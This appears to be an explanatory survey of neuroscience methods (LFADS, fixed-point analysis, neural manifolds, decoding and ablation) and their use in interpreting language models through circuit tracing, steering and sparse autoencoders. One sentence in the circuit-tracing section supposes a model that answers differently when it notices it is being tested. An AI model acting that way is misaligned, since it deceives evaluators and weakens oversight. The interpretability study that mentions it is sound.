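Averaging over trials hides whatever differs between them, but a single trial is very noisy. A neuron firing 20 spikes per second averages 0.1 spikes per 5-millisecond window, so most windows are empty. *LFADS* (Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) proposed recovering the firing rates by assuming that a dynamical system generated the spikes. If activity follows a rule, spikes from every neuron and every part of the trial help to estimate each neuron's rate at each moment.

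LFADS first passes the trial's spike counts to an encoder, a recurrent network that runs through them both forwards and backwards. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of an initial state g₀, and LFADS draws g₀ at random from that distribution. A second recurrent network, the generator, starts from g₀ and runs through the trial. Leaving out constant terms, the equations are

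g_t = RNN(g_(t−1), u_t)

f_t = W_fac g_t

r_t = exp(W_rate f_t)

x_t ~ Poisson(r_t)

Here g_t is the generator's state and f_t is a short list of latent factors, which are patterns of activity that many neurons share. The factors determine the firing rates r_t, which the exponential keeps positive. The spike counts x_t vary randomly around these rates. The generator's weights are the same for every trial, so apart from this random variation, trials can differ only in g₀ and u_t.

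The optional term u_t represents input from outside the recorded area. Another network, the controller, infers u_t at each step from an encoding of the trial and the factors from the previous step.

Training maximises

L = E[Σ_t log P(x_t | r_t) − D(Q(g₀) ‖ P(g₀)) − Σ_t D(Q(u_t) ‖ P(u_t))]

where E is an average over the random draws. The first term is the reconstruction likelihood, the log probability of the recorded spikes given the inferred rates. The other two are penalties on the inferred variables. Q is the distribution that LFADS infers for this trial, and P is a prior, which in the original version is a bell curve centred on zero. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

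If the prior has a variance of 1, the penalty for an inferred input with the same variance and a mean of m is m²/2. An input with a mean of 2 therefore has a penalty of 2, and is worth including only if it raises the log probability of the spikes by more than 2. The penalty favors explaining as much of the activity as possible with the generator alone.

Sussillo and colleagues tested LFADS on spikes from 30 simulated neurons driven by the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations. LFADS recovered the three hidden variables with R² values of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.82. The best results from three older methods were 0.78, 0.73 and 0.37.

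### Single trials in motor cortex

Pandarinath, O'Shea and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders*, applied LFADS to 202 neurons from the motor and premotor cortex of a monkey that made about 2,300 reaches of 108 kinds. The model received only the spikes, with no information about the movements. A linear readout of its inferred rates predicted hand velocity with an average R² of 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative and 0.66 for smoothed spikes. LFADS predicted horizontal velocity from 25 neurons, and vertical velocity from 50, better than the other methods did from all 202.

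When the researchers applied jPCA to the inferred rates, they found rotations in single trials, where smoothed spikes had shown only noise. They then divided the reaches into 19 groups by target direction and trained 19 models, each with a different group left out. The models produced rotations in the same plane for the reaches left out of their training. The starting positions in that plane correlated with those from a model trained on all the reaches, at 0.97 and 0.77 along the two axes.

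This is good evidence that one rule can describe many kinds of reach. It doesn't settle the dispute over where the rotations come from, because this analysis used a version of LFADS without inputs. The generator had to produce the rotations by itself, even if feedback from the rest of the motor system helped produce them in the monkey's motor cortex.

LFADS can also combine recordings of different neurons. Pandarinath and colleagues trained one generator on 44 sessions recorded over 162 days, giving each session its own input matrices for spikes and output matrices for firing rates. Factors from this shared model predicted hand movements better than factors from single-session models, raising R² by an average of 0.22.

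In another experiment, the monkey moved a cursor towards a target, and on a quarter of trials the cursor unexpectedly jumped left or right. This time the model could infer four inputs. Around the time of the jump, the inferred inputs differed between left jumps, right jumps and undisturbed trials. Pandarinath and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the exact shape and timing of such inputs, which may reflect measurement noise or errors in the model. Because the encoder also runs backwards through the recording, an inferred input can appear before the event that caused it. Pandarinath and colleagues also advise against drawing conclusions about the brain's circuitry from the generator's structure.

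### Fixed points and a line attractor for sentiment

A trained recurrent network still needs explaining, whether it imitates a brain area or performs a task of its own. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, start from its fixed points, the states that the network's rule leaves unchanged. For a network that follows dx/dt = F(x), they define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state moves slowly. A computer searches for minima of q, starting from many states that the network visits during its task. Running the network until it settles would find only the stable fixed points, which are attractors.

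They illustrate the method with two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The fixed points are (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). Near each one, a linear rule approximates the motion, and its eigenvalues determine whether disturbances grow or die away. At (1, ½) and (−1, −½), both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are stable. The origin has eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37, which makes it a saddle, a point that the state approaches along one direction and leaves along another. A small push near the saddle determines which stable point the state will reach, so this system can store one bit.

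Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three channels. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each possible memory, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. When they gradually increased the size of a pulse, the network's state passed closer to a saddle until it crossed to a different memory. The saddles therefore seem to control how the network changes its memory.

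In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used the same approach on language. They trained four types of recurrent network to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components captured about 90 percent of the variance, and roughly 500 approximate fixed points lay along a nearly straight curve. This arrangement is a line attractor. The network's state can rest anywhere along the line, so its position can hold a running total. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, words like "horrible" towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

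Near a fixed point, the lasting effect of a word on one mode of the network is approximately

λᵏ r(ℓ·b)

where b is the word's immediate effect on the state, k is the number of tokens since the word, and λ is an eigenvalue. The vector ℓ determines how much of the effect the mode picks up, and r is the direction in which the network stores it. They are related in much the same way as the decoding and encoding axes of dPCA.

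The eigenvalue also determines how long the memory lasts. The time constant, the number of tokens after which the effect falls to 37 percent, is 1/|ln|λ||. The slowest mode had an eigenvalue of about 0.999, which gives a time constant of about 1,000 tokens. The next two had eigenvalues of about 0.99, which gives about 100 tokens. By the end of an average Yelp review, about 175 words long, the slowest mode would retain 84 percent of the first word's effect, and the next two would each retain 17 percent.

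This mechanism amounts to counting positive and negative words, so it cannot explain how a network would handle "not bad". On Yelp reviews, the three more elaborate network designs were 95.1 to 95.8 percent accurate, compared with 93.4 percent for a simple classifier that ignores word order, so they were probably doing more than counting. On IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier did better than all four networks. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines a network trained on artificial text in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" affected the next four. The network had a line attractor, along with quickly decaying modes tied to the two modifiers. With more than two categories, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) explains that N categories need N − 1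 dimensions, so three give a triangle.

The linear approximations had an error of around 10 percent for a single step, but the errors accumulated over a review, and a network built from the approximations classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 percent worse than the original, so the loss of accuracy came from the approximation rather than from linearity itself.

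### Why a good fit does not identify the mechanism

Suppose that a latent variable z takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. It may follow the rule z_t = 0.9z_(t−1) without any input. But the rule z_t = 0.5z_(t−1) + u_t produces the same values if the inputs are 0.4, 0.36, 0.324 and so on. In fact, any rule F fits perfectly with the inputs

u_t = z_t − F(z_(t−1))

The first system retains most of its past at each step and the second loses half of it, but no recording of z alone can distinguish them. Which explanation LFADS produces depends on its penalties and its limit on the number of inputs, which are assumptions rather than evidence. With as many inputs as neurons, it could copy the spikes without learning any dynamics. *BrainWideBench* (2026), which still uses LFADS as a baseline, describes a training method that prevents copying by corrupting a random part of the data and scoring the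 reconstruction only on that part. This method does not determine whether rules or inputs explain the activity.

In their first tests of LFADS, Sussillo and colleagues simulated a chaotic network that received one pulse per trial. LFADS found the time of the pulse on most trials. When the network was more strongly chaotic, LFADS also inferred inputs at times when the network received none, and used them to reproduce the network's own dynamics.

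Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, measured such errors systematically. In this project, which first appeared as the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025), they trained networks on five tasks, generated artificial spikes from them and fitted models to the spikes. Since they had the original networks, they could compare each fitted model with the true dynamics. They distinguish three failures:

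| Failure | What goes wrong | Check that does not require the true system |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | The model misses real features of the activity | Predict the spikes of neurons that the model did not receive |
| Invented features | The model contains latent activity that the real system lacks | Try to recover the latent activity from the predicted firing rates |
| Misattribution | The model attributes the system's own dynamics to outside inputs | None yet |

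Better reconstruction sometimes came with a worse account of the mechanism, so choosing the model with the best fit could mislead a researcher. One of the networks stored a memory in the timing of an oscillation. As Versteeg and colleagues increased the size of the LFADS models they fitted to it, the R² for the firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the share of the models' latent activity that the true latent activity could explain fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The models' latent activity also wrongly suggested that the network stored the memory in its average firing rates.

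Misattribution was harder to detect. Versteeg and colleagues fitted LFADS models to a network performing the three-bit memory task that Sussillo and Barak had used, and had the models infer the network's inputs. Models could reproduce the network's latent activity almost exactly whether or not the inputs they inferred were accurate, but only those with accurate inputs had the expected fixed points. One model with a weak penalty on inputs had no fixed points at any of the eight memories, because its controller maintained the memories through the inferred inputs instead.

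A stronger penalty improved the inferred inputs until the model began to underfit. Researchers studying a real brain don't know the true inputs, so they cannot tune the penalty this way. Versteeg and colleagues also doubt that the best value for one data set would suit another. They expect solving the problem will require recordings from several areas at once and experiments that disturb the activity. A thesis on a simulated decision task, *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, reports that fitted models can match the data without preserving the original network's timescales. Such a model could mislead researchers about how long a system remembers something.

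### Surrogates for language models

Most of what LFADS offers neuroscientists is unnecessary for a language model, because researchers already have the model's inputs, its noise-free activations and the exact rule that produces them. A surrogate fitted to those activations can still provide a simpler description, but even one that fit perfectly would be useless if it were as complicated as the model.

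LFADS would also need changes to suit text. Sussillo and colleagues note that only the Poisson distribution explicitly ties the method to neuroscience, and that another distribution could replace it. But LFADS treats spikes as noisy observations and does not feed them back into the generator. In a language model, each generated token becomes part of the input and can change everything that follows, so a surrogate for text generation has to take those tokens into account. The encoder's backward pass over the data would also be misleading for some questions, because an initial state inferred from a complete response may contain information about the ending even if the language model had not planned it.

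A simpler option is a switching linear model, which neuroscientists already use for spikes. It has several linear rules and a hidden variable s_t that selects one of them at each step:

x_(t+1) = A_(s_t) x_t + b_(s_t) + noise

For a model's written reasoning, each step could be one sentence, and the regimes might correspond to setting up a problem, calculating and checking the result. A good fit would show that a few linear rules predict the activations, but not that the language model has separate modes of reasoning. Several linear rules can approximate one smooth nonlinear rule piece by piece, so the boundaries between regimes may exist only in the surrogate. The regimes might also reflect only differences in wording, since calculations and checks are written with different words. A fair test would therefore measure whether the regimes predict anything that the text alone does not, and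 whether the surrogate still predicts the activations after a researcher changes them.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds a surrogate, called a replacement model, by replacing the language model's feed-forward steps with transcoders and keeping the original attention steps. Transcoders resemble SAEs, but they imitate a computation instead of reconstructing an activation. A transcoder takes the input to a feed-forward step and predicts the step's output using a small number of active features from a large dictionary. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of several later layers.

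According to *Circuit Tracing*, a summary by Knowledge Atlas, the largest replacement model agreed with the original model about the most likely next token on 50 percent of prompts. That is far better than chance, since a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. But on the other half of the prompts, an explanation of the replacement model would explain a different answer from the one the original gave. Small errors in one layer also affect the input to the next, much as they accumulated from word to word in the linear version of the sentiment network.

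To explain a particular answer, researchers therefore use an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt and corrects the replacement model in two ways. It keeps the attention patterns fixed at the values they had in the original model, which makes the direct effects of features on one another linear. It also adds an error node for whatever the transcoders missed:

e_k = m_k − m̂_k

where m_k is the true output of the feed-forward step in layer k and m̂_k is the transcoders' prediction. This has the same form as the input that allowed any rule F to fit the values of z. With the error nodes included, the surrogate reproduces the original's activity on that prompt however poor the transcoders are, so exact agreement is no evidence that the features are right.

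A researcher can calculate error nodes exactly, unlike the inputs that LFADS infers, and see how much of an answer depends on them. If most of the influence on the answer passes through error nodes, the graph explains little.

Changing the features gives better evidence. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page describes a software library that calculates the direct effects of features, error nodes and input tokens on other features and on the output scores. The library also lets a researcher set a feature to a chosen value and check whether the model's output changes as the graph of these effects predicts. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports testing the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took.

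The graphs don't explain why the model attended to some tokens and not others, because the attention patterns are fixed in advance. Suppose a model gives a different answer when it attends to a phrase suggesting that it is being tested. The graph could show how information from that phrase affected the answer, but not why the model attended to it. Changing a feature in the real model can also change attention patterns in later layers, so the effect may differ from the graph's prediction even if every feature in the graph is accurate.

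## Curved representations and how they are found

The sentiment networks stored their running total along a nearly straight line, but some variables don't fit on a line. A compass direction returns to its starting value after a full turn, so a network that represents it smoothly needs states that form a closed loop. Neuroscientists call such a loop, or any other curve or surface on which a population's states lie, a neural manifold. Researchers have also reported manifolds in language models for calendar dates, lengths of text and estimates of probability. Steering a model by adding a vector moves its state in a straight line, so the state soon leaves a curved manifold. However, PCA can also produce convincing curves from data that merely drift.

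### The head-direction ring

Each head-direction cell fires most when the animal's head points in a particular direction, which differs from cell to cell. As the animal turns, different cells become active in sequence, and after a full turn the population state returns to its starting point. The states therefore form a ring. One number, the heading, specifies the position on the ring, so its intrinsic dimension is one, however many cells the experimenters record.

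The ring doesn't depend on the animal's actual heading. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* found it in recordings from mice both awake and in REM sleep. *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding* reports that when animals could neither see nor smell their surroundings, their cells lost their tuning to the actual heading, but the population's states still formed a ring. The circuit itself therefore seems to maintain the ring instead of copying it from the senses.

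Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues (2019), in *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit*, explain that in a ring attractor, states pushed off the ring must flow back to it quickly. If the circuit tracks heading by adding up turns, equal turns must also move the state equal distances along the ring. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, argue that neuroscientists can now rigorously claim that the brain builds and uses such systems. A ring of activations in a language model need not have either property, since it may be only an arrangement of points.

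Researchers use persistent cohomology to detect a ring without judging a plot by eye. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* describes the method as tracking the shape of the data while thickening the data points. As the points grow and merge, holes appear and fill in. Holes produced by noise close quickly, while the hole in a ring lasts. The method can miss real structure in small samples. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* applied it to grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations and whose states together form the surface of a doughnut. During REM sleep, the shape appeared in five of six groups of cells. The sixth group had only 72 cells, which may have been too few.

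### How many dimensions a curve occupies

PCA counts the straight axes needed to contain a curve, and that number can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. Suppose that cell i prefers the direction θ_i and that its rate depends only on how far the heading θ is from it. The rate is then a sum of waves:

x_i(θ) = a₀ + a₁ cos(θ − θ_i) + a₂ cos 2(θ − θ_i) + a₃ cos 3(θ − θ_i) + …

Each frequency in the tuning curve adds two dimensions to the population's activity, one for its cosine and one for its sine. If every cell's tuning is a plain cosine, the ring is a flat circle in two dimensions. If the tuning is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, the first two principal components hold 64 percent of the variance, the first four 92 percent, and the first six 99 percent. Sharper tuning bends the ring through more dimensions, which makes nearby headings easier to tell apart.

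PCA also can't detect structure that doesn't affect variance. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) show three data sets with identical principal components. One is an ordinary cloud of points and another is a single-line drawing of a dinosaur.

### Calendars and line lengths

Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found early examples of circular representations in language models. They grouped SAE dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions or were active on the same tokens, then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year appeared in order around a circle.

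They counted a circle as a single feature if no rotation of the axes could split it into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude, for instance, can be split because they vary more or less independently. A circle's two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero.

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar ones about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

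The researchers then fitted a probe that maps activations to points on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point and replaced its components outside the circle's plane with their average. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) gives a more detailed account, examining how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the current line's length. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model placed the breaks correctly by the third line.

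When the researchers averaged the activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95 percent of their variance in six dimensions. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² does not show that the representation is a straight line. Removing the six dimensions greatly impaired the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise.

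They also changed the model's count directly. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 of 50 characters and the next word was "aluminum", which would not fit. Replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable positions would need either very large activations or very small gaps. A curve also makes it easier to compare the character count with the width of the line of text. An attention head can rotate the curve for counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the dot product between count and width then peaks when the line of text is nearly full. The matching directions had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 afterwards.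 One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

### Why a straight line leaves the curve

Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and a researcher wants to steer from Monday towards Thursday. The two days are 154 degrees apart, so adding half the difference between them moves the state to the midpoint of the straight line joining them, only 0.22 from the centre. The direction is right, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but the signal has less than a quarter of its usual strength. If later layers compute scores for the seven days linearly from this state, the scores will differ much less than usual and the probabilities will spread out. Short steps weaken the signal less, since the midpoint between neighbouring days is still 0.90 from the centre.

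Steering along a straight line causes a different problem when the curve bends through many dimensions. In the extreme case, each day has a direction perpendicular to all the others. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is then half of each, with no component along Tuesday or Wednesday, and stronger steering switches the answer directly from Monday to Thursday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, saw such jumps in Llama 3.1 8B and called them "teleportation". They studied weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Then they steered between every pair of answers in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the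 activation curve.

At each step they measured how far the output p was from the nearest point q on the curve of normal outputs:

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(p_i q_i)

This is zero when the two distributions are identical. The last two columns of the table give the distance added up along the path. The first two give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

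| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight distance | Deviation, steering along the curve | Deviation, straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve deviated 2.8 times less on average, and the probabilities moved through the intermediate answers in order. Part of this advantage is built into the comparison, because the activation curve passes through the average state for Wednesday, which should produce roughly the usual output for Wednesday if that layer determines the answer. Both methods reach the same endpoint, so the choice between them matters only for intermediate values.

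The reverse experiment is less circular. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, the activation curve accounted for 75 to 78 percent of the variation in the activation paths they found, compared with 23 to 42 percent for a straight line. For ages, the curve accounted for only 47 percent and the line for 24 percent, so activations well away from the curve can also produce normal outputs.

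The method also worked on a surface. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring words, from which it learned the layout. Steering along the fitted surface could change the row without changing the column.

Moving a model's state off a curve doesn't always make its answer wrong. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's state to points inside and outside the weekday circle, and the top-ranked day depended mainly on the point's angle. However, they recorded only the top answer, and a weak signal can spread out the probabilities without changing the ranking.

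Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) show side effects more clearly in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution's mean and standard deviation. Its activations lay on one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and on another as the standard deviation varied.

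To steer from a mean of 300 to 500, the researchers added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The predicted mean rose as intended, but the predictions became much more spread out. Following the curve also changed the mean but kept the spread close to 100. A researcher who checked only the mean would have missed this difference.

"Off the curve" here means away from the states for a standard deviation of 100, but the model also reaches states with a larger spread. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to settle. Which states count as normal therefore depends on the prompts used to fit the curve.

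Fitting the curve also requires an ordered set of values. Days and numbers have one, but writing prompts for 50 evenly spaced degrees of honesty is harder, and Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that extending their work to ordinary language is an open problem. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA, which avoids the need to label each point. It reports that the best steering direction differs between regions of a single training set, so using one vector for all of them is a compromise.

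### How an SAE divides a curve

An SAE cannot represent a whole curve with one dictionary entry, because each entry is a single direction. Even a flat circle around the origin needs at least three entries, because an SAE's activations cannot be negative, so two directions would cover only part of the plane. With a large dictionary, the SAE can instead use a separate entry for each stretch of the curve.

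In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the position in a line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and features for later positions covered wider ranges. Two or three were active at a time. The researchers compared the features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. Together, the ten features reproduced the averages for all 150 character counts well.

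Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes:

| Outcome | How the SAE represents the curve | Which features are active together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A small group of features spans the whole curve | The same group at every point |
| Shattering | Each feature covers its own stretch | Almost none |
| Dilution | Many redundant features overlap | Changing, partly overlapping groups |

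They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. These SAEs needed many more features to reconstruct a curve than the curve had linear dimensions, so they were diluting it. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the decade and others for the last digit, which were active for one year in every ten.

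The activations still contain the curve, but a researcher looking at one feature sees only part of it. Changing a single feature can push the state off the curve. Two SAEs can also divide the same curve at different points, which may be one reason dictionaries differ between training runs. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains several earlier disappointing results with SAEs. Their account fits those results, but it wouldn't explain failures on concepts that lie along a single direction.

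Researchers can try to recover a curve by grouping the features that each represent part of it. Bhalla and colleagues did this with an Ising model, originally used in the physics of magnets, which estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to activate together or exclude each other after accounting for all the other features. This method correctly grouped the features of three known curves, whereas grouping them by the similarity of their directions did not. It also found an apparently new curve for uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, the test used only three features per curve, and the researchers call such grouping a workaround because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

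Gurnee and colleagues found the features a useful starting point. They had first tried probes and activation patching without the features, but made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model didn't represent separately. They call the many fragments a "complexity tax", which describing the whole curve can reduce.

### Arcs from random walks

Researchers usually first see a curve in a PCA plot, and PCA bends almost any gradually changing data. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a walk that takes independent random steps in many more dimensions than there are steps. They proved that when the walk is long, its position on component k at step t of n is proportional to

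cos(πkt/n)

and that this component holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore holds about 61 percent and the second about 15 percent. Because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. The walk looks like a smooth arc in two dimensions even though its steps have no preferred direction.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied how a network's weights change during training, but their result applies to any sequence of vectors, including average activations for successive ages or dates. According to Dyer and Kording, Maxwell Shinn showed in 2023 that PCA also produces oscillations from signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) gives the usual signs of these "phantom oscillations": each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance.

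A ring differs from such an arc mainly in that its ends meet. In a high-dimensional random walk, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the distance between two points m steps apart is about √m times the length of one step. The last of seven consecutive points is therefore about √6, or 2.4, step lengths from the first, while the last of seven weekdays evenly spaced around a ring is only one step length from the first.

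| Measure | Evenly spaced ring | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first two components | Equal | About 4 to 1 |
| Distance from the last of n points to the first | One step | √(n − 1) steps |
| Long-lasting hole | One | None |

A suitable null model therefore consists of open random walks with the same number of points, step sizes and noise as the real data. The researcher applies the same analysis to each walk, and a real ring should have a smaller gap and a longer-lasting hole than nearly all of them. Completely scrambled data would be too weak a comparison, because scrambling also removes the smoothness, so even an open arc would pass. The measurements should use distances in the full activation space, because even an open random walk crosses itself and encloses a loop in a plot of its second and third components.

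Held-out data provide another check. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) fitted PCA to the first half of a random walk and projected the second half onto the same axes, where the first component largely lost its dominance. With a language model, researchers can fit the axes on some prompts and project others onto them. This exposes curves that arise by chance, but a real, gradual change from one value to the next will produce an arc in both sets.

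The weekday and month circles close in calendar order. Engels and colleagues also reported a circle for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, but a closed ring would be harder to explain there because there is no obvious reason for 1999 to be next to 1900. Their interventions covered only weekdays and months, so the curve for years may be an arc of the kind that PCA produces from any smooth sequence.

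The same formula helps to interpret the line-length curve, although that curve was not expected to close. Six components of a random walk hold about 91 percent of the variance, close to the 95 percent in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the high share is not distinctive. Nor are the curve's ripples, which Gurnee and colleagues reproduced by taking vectors that resemble only their neighbours and compressing them into a few dimensions. There is stronger evidence that the model uses the curve, because it broke lines in different places when the researchers changed the count.

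## Interventions that test whether decoded information is used

A good probe score or a clear shape in the activations shows only that the activations contain information about a variable. To find out whether a system uses that information, researchers change its activity and look for a change in its behaviour. These experiments are far easier in a language model than in a brain, but their results can be misleading.

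### What decoding leaves open

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, they have strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They count activity as a representation only if it plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. The usual defence of the dictum is that a linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, much as a neuron does, so any information the classifier can decode should also be available to the rest of the brain.

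Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier will use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does. Their best example comes from functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. Most neurons in V5, an area specialised for motion, encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Yet classifiers decoded visual motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 and only 65 percent from V5, probably because responses in early visual areas have a directional bias that V5 lacks.

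Failure to decode information can also mislead, because the information may still be present. In monkeys, recordings from single neurons show that some face areas strongly represent a face's identity, but decoding from functional MRI did not detect it.

Decoding results from brain recordings are hard to interpret partly because each measured block of tissue combines signals from many neurons. A probe on a language model uses exact activations, but it can still decode information that the model doesn't use. Training finds whatever combination of units separates the labels, and later layers may not compute that combination. The model may also represent the information in a different format from the one the probe decodes. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features, because each system maps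 onto the other.

Decoding is stronger evidence that the brain uses information when the result is linked to behaviour. In one imaging experiment, researchers could decode the category of a shape from both early visual cortex and a later area that responds to objects, but in the later area they could do so only on trials where the person answered correctly. This suggests that the answers depended on the later area. Ritchie and colleagues still consider such evidence insufficient, because information can correlate with behaviour without the behaviour depending on it. They recommend testing a psychological model of how the observer uses the activity. For example, people respond faster when the activity lies further from the classifier's boundary, as one theory of perceptual decisions predicts.

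In *Measuring Stimulus-Evoked Neurophysiological Differentiation in Distinct Populations of Neurons*, Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2022) measured how many distinct patterns of activity occurred in the visual cortex of mice, without using the stimulus labels. This measure identified specific layers of the cortex that distinguished natural from artificial stimuli, whereas decoding accuracy did not identify specific layers. The two methods can therefore give different answers about where a difference matters, and neither can show which answer is right because neither changes the activity.

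### Lesions, stimulation and patching

Two of the main interventions on language models have counterparts in neuroscience. Ablation corresponds to a lesion, or to temporarily silencing some tissue. Steering resembles optogenetic stimulation, in which experimenters make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then activate them with light. Steering is more precise, because the vector added to the model's activations can specify a different change for every unit.

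In activation patching, a researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save the activity of one component, and insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component carried information about the landmark that affected the answer. Neuroscience has no close counterpart, because an experimenter would have to impose on thousands of an animal's neurons the exact activity from another trial while leaving the rest of the brain as it was.

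| Brain | Language model | What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion or silencing | Ablation | Removes a component's or direction's usual signal | Loss of an ability | The ability depends on that signal under the conditions tested |
| Optogenetic stimulation | Steering | Moves activity in a chosen direction | Shift in behaviour | A change in that direction is enough to alter the behaviour |
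| None | Activation patching | Replaces activity with activity from another input | Whether the output moves towards the other input's output | The replaced activity carries a difference between the inputs that can affect the output |

None of these results shows that a component is specialised for the behaviour. An ablation can destroy an ability by damaging something that many abilities share, as lesions of a simulated microprocessor illustrate. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because other components may do the same job.

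### Backup components

Suppose two attention heads send the same signal and later layers need only one of them. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) reports a case like this in GPT-2 small. The experiment tested induction, a model's ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Wang measured the "induction gain", which is how much better the model predicted the second block than the first. Because the tokens are random, the gain comes from copying.

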